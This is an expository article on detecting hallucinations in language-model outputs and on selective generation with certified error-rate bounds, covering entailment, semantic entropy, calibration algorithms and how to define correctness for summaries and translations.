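# Hallucination detection and selective generation in summarisation, translation and open-ended text

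## Hallucination, entailment and the option to abstain

A large language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word. This step does not check the text against a document or the facts, so the result can be fluent but wrong. Researchers call generated content a hallucination if its source does not support it or if it is factually false. Hallucination detection means finding such content automatically. Selective generation uses detection to return an output only when some rule accepts it, and otherwise abstains, for instance by answering "I don't know".

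Researchers have developed selective generation most fully for question answering, where answers are a phrase or a sentence long and there is usually a reference answer to compare them with. The same methods are harder to apply to summaries, translations and long free-form texts, and the first difficulty is defining "hallucination".

### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is unfaithful if its source text doesn't support it, and not factual if it is false about the world. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, give an example of a summary that has only one of these faults. A news text reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary says it landed on Ryugu. The asteroid was Ryugu, but the text never names it, so the summary is factual but unfaithful. If the summary said "Bennu" instead,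 it would be neither factual nor faithful. A summary that copies a mistake from its source is faithful but false.

Automatic checkers also miss true additions like "Ryugu" most often. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four large models from 2024 to list everything in a summary that the source did not support, then sorted 150 of each model's misses by type. For every model, the most common miss was a true detail that the source lacked. When annotators swapped such details for false ones of the same kind (for example, another British city for London), checking caught 88.1% of the altered versions. The models probably missed the true details because they were partly comparing the summary with what they had learned in training, although their instructions mentioned only the source.

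Whether "Ryugu" counts as an error depends on what the summary is for. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which garble material from the article, from extrinsic ones, which add material the article does not contain. For instance, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on whether summaries may add such facts, but favoured allowing them when they are true. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from the systems of the time were erroneous. However, the annotators also marked unsupported content in 76.9% of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists, which researchers use as references and treat as correct.

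Usage has not settled since. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the word for confident errors and classify hedged ones ("I'm not sure, but maybe") separately, since a hedge at least warns the reader. "Confabulation" is even less settled, with nearly opposite meanings in two papers that share an author. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed, while Kim and colleagues use it for answers that stay wrong however the question is rephrased.

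### Entailment and its three labels

The usual test of whether a text supports an output is entailment. One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if the hypothesis is true whenever the premise is. Annotators apply a looser standard, asking whether an ordinary reader of the premise would take the hypothesis to be true. A natural language inference (NLI) model classifies a premise-hypothesis pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction.

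Such models need training data. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected some 570,000 pairs, about a hundred times more than earlier collections. They showed crowdworkers the caption of a photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Their instructions included this example.

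| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. | Entailment |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction |

The direction of entailment matters: a sentence about two dogs running outdoors entails that there are animals outdoors, but the reverse does not hold, because the animals could be cows. To check whether a summary is faithful, one takes the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. The Ryugu sentence is then neutral, so a checker that looks only for contradictions will not flag it, because a landing on an unnamed asteroid neither establishes nor rules out a landing on Ryugu.

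Neutral is also the label on which people agree least. Bowman and colleagues had five annotators label about 57,000 of the pairs, and all five agreed on 58% of them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, but some is inherent in the task. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe one event, and is neutral to it if they describe two. Using photo captions kept this problem small because both sentences were tied to a single scene. It also kept the texts much shorter than a news article, with premises averaging 14 words or word-pieces and hypotheses 8.

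In question answering, the roles differ again. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses the generated answer as the premise and the known correct answer, written as a full sentence, as the hypothesis. The older criterion, exact match, rejects any answer in different words, so a system tuned to it abstains far too often. Entailment accepts paraphrases, but it also accepts answers that add information, without checking whether the addition is true. For example, "Orwell wrote *1984* in 1920" entails that Orwell wrote *1984*, although the date is wrong. One-line answers have little room for such additions.

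### Returning some outputs and withholding others

A selective generator combines a model that produces an output with a rule that decides whether the user sees it. The simplest rule compares a single number computed for the output, the selection score, with a threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for Generative Language Models* (Panov, 2025) illustrates this with an uncertainty score and a threshold of 0.3. The system shows the user "George Orwell" as the author of *1984*, which has an uncertainty of 0.12, but replaces "Toronto" as the capital of Canada, which has 0.58, with "I don't know". In Panov's invented figures, the system keeps 70% of its answers, and accuracy rises from 80% on all answers to 95% on those it keeps. The rule also withholds some correct answers, since the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the user sees only 66 or 67 of those correct answers.

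Two quantities describe the trade. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system returns an output; Lee and colleagues call it selection efficiency. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of returned outputs that are wrong:

FDR = P(output is wrong | system returned it)

Lee and colleagues call the error rate FDR-E when "wrong" means that the output fails an entailment test. The rate is calculated only over outputs that the system does not withhold. Here are ten invented outputs, each with a score that rises with confidence.

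| Output | Selection score | Correct? | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | yes | returned | returned |
| 2 | 0.93 | yes | returned | returned |
| 3 | 0.91 | no | returned | returned |
| 4 | 0.88 | yes | returned | returned |
| 5 | 0.82 | yes | returned | returned |
| 6 | 0.74 | yes | withheld | returned |
| 7 | 0.66 | no | withheld | returned |
| 8 | 0.59 | yes | withheld | returned |
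| 9 | 0.43 | no | withheld | withheld |
| 10 | 0.31 | no | withheld | withheld |
| **Coverage** | | | 5/10 = 50% | 8/10 = 80% |
| **FDR** | | | 1/5 = 20% | 2/8 = 25% |

Without any rule, the error rate would be 40%. The lower threshold reduces it to 25% by removing two outputs, both of them wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.80 removes three more outputs, two of them correct, and reduces the error rate by another five points. Output 3 is wrong but has a high score, and a threshold strict enough to remove it would leave the system answering two inputs in ten.

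A score that better separates correct outputs from wrong ones allows a better trade-off. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In the table, 19 of the 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong output are ranked correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

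Developers also have to choose the threshold. Choosing it on the same outputs used to report the error rate makes that rate look too low, so they use a calibration set of labelled examples kept separate from the test data. Ten examples would be far too few. If the system returned outputs for only five of them, and each had a 50% chance of being wrong, it would still show at most one error about 19% of the time. Lee and colleagues' algorithm accounts for this chance variation and guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the FDR stays below a chosen limit, provided that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

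### Agreement between samples

One possible score is the probability the model assigned to its own words, but that number mixes doubt about the answer with doubt about the phrasing. Another is sample consistency, which measures how far the model's answers agree in meaning when it answers the same question several times with some randomness in its word choice. A model that answers Paris every time is probably more reliable on that question than one that answers Lyon, Marseille, Paris and Bordeaux.

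Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned this into a number, semantic entropy. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, with the question attached to both, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing.
3. Add up the probability in each group and take the entropy over the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of a group.

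Grouping answers by meaning can change whether a model appears uncertain. Suppose a model gives "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, because most of the uncertainty was about wording rather than about which city was correct.

Many commercial models do not expose their probabilities. For those, Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version in which p is simply the share of samples in each group. Say that ten samples for the capital of Australia give Canberra five times, Sydney three times and Melbourne twice. The entropy is

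−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten samples in one group would give 0, and ten samples in ten groups would give 2.30. High entropy signals doubt, so a selective generator returns the answer when the entropy is below the threshold.

This works fairly well on short answers. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of task and model, with ten samples per question, and obtained an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over raw strings reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.698. Kuhn and colleagues had already observed the mechanism on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where ten samples contained an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

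Semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples, so it can miss a popular misconception that a model has learned and repeats in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such cases. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well it detects repeated errors. They collected wrong answers from four models, drew 15 further samples for each question, and separated the errors that all 15 samples repeated from those that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on the errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

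That collapse is partly due to how the errors were selected, since errors chosen for their consistency will have almost no entropy. More worryingly, Tan and colleagues also found that across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer with size, while repeated ones held steady or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, a growing share of the errors left in better models will be ones that resampling cannot reveal. Checking against a second model helps somewhat, since a larger model from another family consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which the first model repeated an error. The weakness also extends beyond semantic entropy. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors, which on average missed half of the errors that a model kept asserting after being explicitly invited to say "I don't know", though the detectors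 differed widely.

### Why short answers are the easy case

A short answer usually states one fact, and paraphrases of one fact are easy to group. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment test was right about whether answers meant the same thing 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on a second set of questions. They chose question answering over summarisation because its correct answers are easier to establish without expensive human judgement. The grouping can still fail on short answers. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers fell into separate groups and a correct answer looked doubtful.

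The threshold rule also applies to translation and summarisation, as Panov notes, but these tasks create two difficulties for the score and the label "correct". First, the outputs are longer. A paragraph makes many statements, some of which may be true and others false, and two sampled paragraphs can agree on half of them, so Farquhar and colleagues split long texts into single claims before computing any entropy. Second, there are more acceptable outputs. Two good summaries of the same article can pick out different facts, so that neither entails the other, and semantic entropy rises although neither summary contains a mistake.

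## The question-answering procedure and its guarantee

Lee and colleagues leave the question-answering model unchanged and learn only a rule for choosing which of its answers to return. In their main experiment, they aim to be 98% confident that at most a quarter of the returned answers are wrong, but users can change both numbers. The supervised version learns the rule only from answers that people have labelled as correct or incorrect, while the semi-supervised version also uses unlabelled answers.

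### When an answer counts as correct

The method adapts an earlier one for image classifiers from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). Exact match works for image classifiers because they pick from a fixed list of labels, but exact match fails for sentences. When asked who plays Draco Malfoy, one model answered "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton". Exact match counts this as an error because the reference was "Thomas Andrew Felton plays Draco Malfoy in the Harry Potter movies".

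Counting so many good answers as errors makes every threshold look unsafe. Lee and colleagues split their data for GPT-3.5-Turbo at random 100 times and ran the method on each split. With exact match, it never found a threshold it could certify as meeting the 25% limit, whereas the supervised version with entailment labels found one every time.

Under the entailment criterion, the error rate to control is

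FDR-E = P(G(x) does not entail y | system returned G(x)),

where x is the question, G(x) is the model's answer and y is the reference. The researchers labelled by hand whether each answer entailed its reference.

The annotators' labels were sometimes looser than this definition. For the release date of the film about Benjamin Button, the reference answer was December 25, 2008, and the model's answer was only the year, 2008. The year does not entail the full date, but the paper lists the answer as correct, and most readers would probably agree. The method therefore controls the error rate by the annotators' standard, which can differ from the error rate under the formal definition.

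### Choosing a threshold from labelled answers

In the supervised version, every answer in the calibration set has a selection score and a human label. The algorithm then searches for the lowest threshold that it can show to be safe:

1. Sort the answers by score and take the middle score as the first candidate threshold.
2. Count the answers that score at least this much (n) and the wrong ones among them (k).
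3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate at this threshold.
4. If the bound is within the limit, try a lower threshold, which returns more answers. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

The bound in step 3 allows for luck in the calibration set. It is the smallest error rate θ for which

P(k or fewer errors in n answers, if each is wrong with probability θ) ≤ δ,

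where δ is the chance of failure that the user accepts, here 0.02. Any higher error rate would have produced so few errors even more rarely.

Suppose 200 calibration answers pass a threshold and 30 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 15%, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 21%. The algorithm also divides δ by the number of search steps, because each threshold it tests is another chance to accept a bad one by luck. The calibration set for GPT-3.5-Turbo had 3,676 labelled answers, so the search takes 12 steps. Dividing a δ of 0.02 by 12 raises the bound to about 24%, which is just low enough to accept the threshold.

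Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to image classification on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier returned a result for almost 60% of the images, and they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that, when it did, the true label was missing from its top five guesses at most 2% of the time.

The search has two weaknesses. The first is that lowering the threshold doesn't always raise the error rate. In the table of ten outputs in the previous section, lowering the threshold to admit outputs 2 to 8 one at a time gives error rates of 0, 33, 25, 20, 17, 29 and 25%. A search that halves the range can therefore discard the half that contains a lower, acceptable threshold, which reduces coverage. Lee and colleagues prove that lowering the threshold never reduces the true error rate if the score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that every score equals the proportion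 of answers with that score that are correct (80% for a score of 0.8). They also note that such scores are hard to obtain for language models.

The second weakness is in the proof. The binomial bound holds for a threshold that someone fixes in advance, but the search picks each new threshold after looking at the labels. It divides δ by the number of thresholds it visits, although it could have visited many others if the labels had come out differently. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, avoid this problem. They fix a list of K thresholds before seeing any calibration outcomes, test each one with a failure chance of δ/K, and keep the passing threshold that returns the most answers. (Their printed pseudocode leaves out the division by K, so anyone implementing the method should follow the theorem.)

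Other rules can exceed the target error rate when they choose thresholds from the data. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, study a rival rule, LEC, which takes the most permissive threshold that passes a test on the calibration data. They construct an exact case in which LEC's error rate exceeds the target even though calibration and test examples come from the same distribution. Their repair starts from a threshold already known to be safe and searches only a limited distance beyond it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead derives a bound from how much the chosen threshold can change when one calibration example is left out. Lee and colleagues' rule is more cautious than LEC, and the error rates they measured were well below the limit, so there is no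 sign that the gap in their proof mattered in practice.

### Using answers without labels

Entailment labels take a lot of work to collect because a person has to read each answer next to its reference. The semi-supervised version adds answers that have a reference but no human label, and an NLI model gives them labels, called pseudo-labels.

The NLI model's score for an answer is one minus the probability that the answer contradicts the reference, so a neutral pair can score as highly as an entailing one. An answer gets the pseudo-label "correct" if its score reaches a cut-off. All the answers that would reach it make up Lee and colleagues' "estimated entailment set".

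The procedure chooses the cut-off on the human-labelled answers using conformal prediction, a family of methods that set cut-offs with a guaranteed error rate. Here the error is a false entailment, a wrong answer that the NLI model passes. The algorithm looks for the lowest cut-off at which, with high confidence, false entailments make up at most a chosen share of the answers. This is easier than searching for a selection threshold, because lowering the cut-off can only add false entailments, while the number of answers they are divided by stays the same.

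The pseudo-labels will still contain mistakes in both directions. Here is an invented example with 100 returned answers.

| | Pseudo-label "correct" | Pseudo-label "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Actually correct | 74 | 6 |
| Actually wrong | 4 | 16 |

According to the pseudo-labels, 22 answers are wrong. The true number is 20, and one can recover it by adding the 4 wrong answers that the NLI model passed and subtracting the 6 correct ones that it rejected. In general,

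true error rate = pseudo-label error rate + false entailments − false rejections,

with each term a share of the returned answers.

The unlabelled answers give a good estimate of the first term because there are many of them. The human-labelled answers give estimates of the other two. To get an upper bound on the true error rate, the algorithm uses upper bounds for the first two terms and a lower bound for the third. It tries five limits on false entailment and keeps the one with the lowest total. It then combines this result with the direct bound from the human-labelled answers, weighting each by its share of the data.

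A poor NLI model therefore doesn't make the guarantee false. The human labels reveal how often the model is wrong, and a worse model just produces a looser bound, which leads the system to abstain more. It also follows that pseudo-labels can't replace human labels altogether. The human-labelled answers have to be a random subset, too. If annotators labelled only the easy cases, the algorithm would underestimate the NLI model's mistakes. (The proof takes another shortcut here, since the same labelled answers set the cut-off and then measure its false rejections.)

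### Two selection scores and a rule for choosing

The method needs a selection score, and Lee and colleagues try two. The first is the answer's probability, the product of the probabilities the model gave to each successive word or word-piece. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so ten word-pieces with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.60, and a hundred give 0.006. This effect matters little when every answer is a single sentence.

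The second score is a form of sample consistency. The NLI model compares several further samples with the original answer, and the score is the average of one minus the probability of contradiction. Unlike semantic entropy, it doesn't group the samples by meaning, and it treats a neutral sample much like one that agrees. This works reasonably well for short factual questions, because different answers, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney", usually contradict each other. It may work less well for paragraphs, which can differ a lot in content without contradicting each other.

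Since it is hard to predict which score will work better, the algorithm builds three rules: one with a threshold on probability, one with a threshold on consistency, and one that requires an answer to pass both. Among the rules with an error bound within the limit, it chooses the one with the highest bound, because a rule with a higher bound usually returns more answers. If no rule meets the limit, it chooses the one with the lowest bound.

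This was useful because a different score did better on each of the two question sets that Lee and colleagues tried. The table gives coverage for GPT-3.5-Turbo with the semi-supervised method.

| Questions | Error limit | Probability alone | Consistency alone | Automatic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25% | 28.3% (limit not certified) | 77.7% | 73.3% |
| SQuAD | 15% | 86.1% | 21.6% | 85.0% |

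Choosing consistency based on the first set would have lost three quarters of the possible coverage on the second. The automatic choice came within five points of the better score on both sets. It loses a little coverage because testing three rules means dividing the allowed chance of failure among them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that their theorem holds for any score, though a badly skewed one can leave the bound far from the target. If the score were random noise, the error rate would be about the same at every threshold, and the algorithm would report that it couldn't reach any limit below that rate. The errors that Tan and colleagues studied, which a model repeats in every sample, also make strict limits unreachable because they get high consistency scores. The human labels still count them as errors, so the calibration set will show that those limits can't be met with this score.

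### Results on two older models

The main experiment used Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. Lee and colleagues labelled 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and used 80% of each set for calibration and 20% for testing. The semi-supervised method used only three quarters of the calibration labels, plus 10,000 unlabelled answers. With a limit of 0.25 and a confidence of 0.98, it gave these results:

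| Model | FDR-E on test data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.159 | 0.733 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.069 | 0.317 |

Both models are long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a current system would have to abstain. The gap between the error rates and the limit is more informative. Alpaca-7B withheld more than two thirds of its answers, and its error rate was 7%, well below the 25% the user had allowed. Lee and colleagues list this gap as a limitation and say a tighter bound may be needed.

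One likely reason is that the method has to bound many things at once. One of the three rules requires an answer to pass both scores, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo this means testing up to 14 × 14 pairs of thresholds. The allowed chance of failure is divided among the rules and then among the pairs, so each pair gets 1/588 of it, before further divisions. The margin grows only slowly with such divisions, but the limit on false entailment also adds directly to the bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv needed only one bound per threshold and came much closer to their limit. On a set of small images, their classifier had a test error of 2.6% with a limit of 3%.

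The supervised version did better than the paper's main comparison suggests. Lee and colleagues compare the semi-supervised method's coverage of 73.3% on GPT-3.5-Turbo with 75.4% for the supervised version, but the second figure is an average over the two scores. With the better score, sample consistency, the supervised version returned 86.0% of the answers with an error rate of 22.1%. The semi-supervised method needed a quarter fewer labels and selected its score automatically, but its coverage was about 13 percentage points lower.

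Two simpler methods used the NLI model's pseudo-labels without bounding the mistakes in them. On this data, with sample consistency as the score, they returned 79% and 82% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, more than the certified method did, and their error rates of 18% and 20% were within the limit. But users of these methods would have had no warning if the NLI model had been much worse on a new kind of text.

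### What the theorem promises

The algorithm returns a selection rule together with a number Û, its upper bound on the error rate. The theorem states that

P(FDR-E ≤ Û) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. With δ = 0.02, if a hundred teams each collected their own calibration set and ran the algorithm, about 98 or more would end up with a rule whose true error rate was no higher than its reported bound.

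If no rule has a bound within the user's limit, the algorithm still returns the rule with the lowest bound, and the user has to check Û to notice that the limit was not met. Dong and Shinnou return no threshold in this case, which seems safer for a system that runs unattended.

This guarantee is stronger than the one Wang and colleagues give for their repaired version of LEC. Theirs limits only the error rate averaged over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit.

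Even the stronger guarantee applies only to the average over all returned answers. A system with a 10% error rate overall could be wrong on half of the medical questions it answers, if such questions are rare. The theorem doesn't guarantee any particular coverage either, so a rule that returns almost nothing can satisfy it.

It also depends on three assumptions.

The guarantee requires the calibration questions and later questions to be independent draws from the same distribution. A rule calibrated on trivia has no guarantee on legal questions, or on trivia about events after the calibration set was collected. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops this assumption and keeps updating the rule from feedback on the answers the system returns.

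The proof assumes that the human labels are correct. If annotators mistakenly approve wrong answers amounting to 5% of those returned, the true error rate could be as high as 30% under a certified limit of 25%. More calibration data with the same mistakes wouldn't close this gap.

The generator must stay fixed because the labels apply to one model's answers. If the model changes, the same questions need new labels. Lee and colleagues have the model always choose the most likely next word or word-piece, which gives the same answer each time. Random sampling is also allowed, but Dong and Shinnou's version of the assumption requires the model and its sampling settings to stay the same during calibration and use. A provider that updates a model without announcing it or changing its name would break this condition.

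### Other definitions of correct

Nothing in the core argument is specific to entailment. Lee and colleagues first state the problem for an arbitrary relation R between an output and a reference:

error rate = P((G(x), y) is not in R | system returned G(x)).

The supervised algorithm uses only a score and a yes-or-no label for each output, so it would run the same way if the label meant "this summary is faithful to its source" or "this translation has no serious error". The semi-supervised version also needs an automatic checker that predicts the label. Any checker will work, but a poor one gives a looser bound.

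Later versions for question answering are equally flexible about how answers are judged. Dong and Shinnou let the user supply any criterion for an acceptable answer, and *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which applies a similar binomial bound, accepts any yes-or-no test. But these papers, like Lee and colleagues', report experiments only on question answering, including questions about images in COIN's case.

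The best evidence that the framework can be applied to another task comes from code generation. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025), co-written by two of Lee's co-authors, keeps the framework but replaces textual entailment with a relation based on running the program. A testing tool feeds many varied inputs to a known correct solution and records the outputs. A generated program counts as correct if it produces the same outputs on a large enough share of these tests.

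On APPS, a set of programming problems, 43% of GPT-4o's programs were wrong by this standard. With a limit of 30%, selection reduced the error rate to 22% at a coverage of 34%. An exact-match version, which compared the text of the generated program with that of the solution, returned almost nothing. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so exact match does even worse here than on one-sentence answers.

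Jeong and colleagues had to choose the new relation and decide how strict to make it. In these experiments a program needed to pass only 65% of the tests, so one that failed a third of them could count as correct. The theorem would still hold if the requirement were 99%. It limits how often returned outputs violate the chosen relation, but it doesn't establish whether that relation is worth enforcing.

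Code is also unusually easy to label, because a computer can run hundreds of tests on each program without anyone reading it. Summaries and translations can't be run this way, so someone has to define "correct" for a task with many acceptable outputs, and people then have to apply that definition to a large sample of outputs from the model in use. The automatic checker also needs something to compare the outputs without human labels with. For a summary or a translation this could be the source, but an open-ended text may have neither a source nor a reference.

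## Defining a correct output when many are acceptable

To use the algorithm of Lee and colleagues for summaries or translations, a developer must redefine what counts as a correct output. The definition must specify which text is the premise, which direction entailment must run, how much text each judgement covers, and whether a neutral result counts as correct. For question answering, Lee and colleagues required the whole answer to entail the reference, though their automatic score also accepted neutral pairs. Longer texts complicate all four choices.

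### Why a reference is not enough

Here is an invented news text:

> Norbridge council voted by seven to four on Tuesday to close the Bridge Street car park and build a library there. The library is due to open in 2028. A petition against the closure had gathered 1,200 signatures.

The reference summary is "Norbridge council voted to build a library on the site of the Bridge Street car park." A model might write any of these four summaries instead.

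| Summary | Does it entail the reference? | Does the source entail it? | Does the source contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A petition against closing the Bridge Street car park gathered 1,200 signatures. | no | yes | no |
| B. Norbridge council voted to build a £4 million library on the site of the Bridge Street car park. | yes | no | no |
| C. Norbridge council voted unanimously to build a library on the site of the Bridge Street car park. | yes | no | yes |
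| D. Norbridge has a car park on Bridge Street. | no | yes | no |

The question-answering rule, "the output entails the reference", rejects summary A, although everything in A comes from the article, because A is about the petition and the reference happens to be about the council vote. The same rule accepts summary B, which contains everything in the reference plus an invented price, and summary C, which contradicts the article.

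The rule works better for short answers because the question determines which fact the answer must state. An article doesn't determine which of its facts belong in a summary, so a reference records only one person's selection. With more references, the rule would accept some summaries like A, but it would still accept B.

One could instead require the output and the reference to entail each other, the kind of equivalence that Chen and Eger (2022) propose in *MENLI*. This would reject B and C, but also A and any summary that mentioned the opening date. When a summary is compared with the source, Chen and Eger note that the source should entail the summary and that equivalence is the wrong test.

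References help to show whether a summary covers the right content. Chen and Eger scored summaries against references and found that the scores agreed best with human ratings when the summary was the premise, as in question answering. Those ratings included relevance, which a reference can help to judge. But a reference can't show whether an extra detail in the summary appears in the source.

### Choosing what to check against

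The text used for comparison determines what "correct" means.

| Output checked against | What a pass means | Available in use? | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reference | It agrees with one acceptable output | No | Rejects other good outputs |
| The source | It is faithful | Yes, for summaries and translations | Passes errors copied from the source |
| Retrieved evidence | It is factual, as far as the evidence goes | Yes, at the cost of a search | Rejects true claims that the search can't confirm |
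| Other samples | The model's outputs agree | Yes, at the cost of generating them | Passes errors that the model repeats |

References exist only for calibration and test data. To answer a real user's question, a question answering system therefore needs a stand-in as its selection score, such as probability or sample consistency. In summarisation and translation, the source is always available, so the check that defines a correct output can also be used to decide whether to return it.

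*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores each sentence of a medical summary against the source. While the system is running, a small model, GPT-5-mini, compares the sentence with the source five times, rating it each time as supported, partly supported or unsupported, and the average rating is the score. The system uses human-written references only beforehand, when a larger model judges from them which source sentences are important.

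If one checker supplies both the score and the calibration labels, the measured error rate leaves out the checker's own mistakes, because a hallucination that it always misses gets a high score and the label "correct". The labels should come from a more reliable source than the score, ideally from people. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 for most of their labels, and they state their guarantees with respect to those labels. On 46 documents that two clinicians also labelled, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians about which documents contained hallucinations about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. Every pair of annotators agreed less on individual sentences.

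### Additions, omissions and the direction of entailment

*Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (Deng, Tan and colleagues, 2021) sorts writing tasks by what should happen to the information in the source. A summary compresses it, so everything in the summary should come from the source. A translation or restyled text should contain "all and only" the information in the source. Dialogue and stories may add new information.

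The source should therefore entail the summary. This requirement catches the additions in B and C but not omissions, so summary D passes although it leaves out all the news. Also requiring the summary to entail the source wouldn't work, because every summary leaves something out.

A test for omissions has to specify what was worth including. Bedi and colleagues count a source sentence as an omission if it is important and the summary doesn't cover it, even in other words. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) presents a method that builds summaries from sentences copied from the source and aims to keep at least a required fraction β of the important ones.

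Importance is partly a matter of opinion. When Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians mark omissions, the clinicians' agreement was 0.85 for summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 for consultation notes, where 1 is perfect agreement. A rule that allowed no omissions would also reject practically every short summary of long hospital records. In one set of discharge summaries, the sources averaged 359 sentences and the summaries about 36, and GPT-5 labelled 61% of the source sentences as omissions.

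Translations need both directions. Suppose the source says, in German, that the train leaves at eight from platform 3. The source entails "The train leaves at eight", but this translation doesn't entail the source, because the platform is missing. "The train leaves at eight from platform 3 and is full" has the opposite fault. Deng and colleagues combine the two directions in one score:

preservation = 2pr / (p + r),

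where p is the average degree to which the output's words have support in the source, and r is the average degree to which the source's words have support in the output. An output with no additions (p = 1) that covers half the source (r = 0.5) gets 0.67. Deng and colleagues tested this on style transfer, such as making a text more formal, and found that using both directions was crucial. Chen and Eger tried five formulas in three directions for translation and also found that averaging the entailment probability over both directions was a good general choice. For a yes-or-no label, it is safer to require each direction to pass separately, since an average lets a good result in one direction hide a failure in the other.

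Strict equivalence is still a slightly too strict standard for translation, because languages differ in what a writer has to state. Chen and Eger give the example of a Chinese sentence about something bought for a son, which doesn't specify whose son. The system wrote "his son", which counted as an error, and the better translation was "my son", though the Chinese sentence alone entails neither. Annotators have to use the context, and the labelling instructions should specify how much of it to use.

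### Deciding what neutral means

The automatic score in the question-answering work penalises only contradictions. The article doesn't mention the cost, so summary B would pass even with the source as the premise.

Most unfaithful content in summaries is neutral, meaning that the source neither supports nor contradicts it. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries by GPT-5 and other models. About 15% were unfaithful; 12% contained unsupported material and only about 3% contradicted the source. Checking only for contradictions would have missed four out of five unfaithful sentences, even with a perfect checker.

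The pattern is stronger when the premise is evidence from a web search. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people compare 320 claims from long model outputs with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Accepting everything that wasn't contradicted would mean accepting 97% of the claims.

The obvious alternative is to count neutral as wrong, but that rejects some sentences that most readers would accept. One article in Ding and colleagues' data says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. This follows only if one knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Ding and colleagues therefore divide the neutral label in two. With D for the document, E for knowledge of the world and s for the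 sentence, and given that D neither entails nor contradicts s,

- s is *out-dependent* if D and E together entail s;
- s is *fabricated* if they don't.

About 9% of the sentences were out-dependent. The Ryugu summary from the first section belongs in this group, while the "Bennu" version would be fabricated. The £4 million price in the Norbridge example is out-dependent if the council's published budget supports it, and fabricated if nothing outside the article does.

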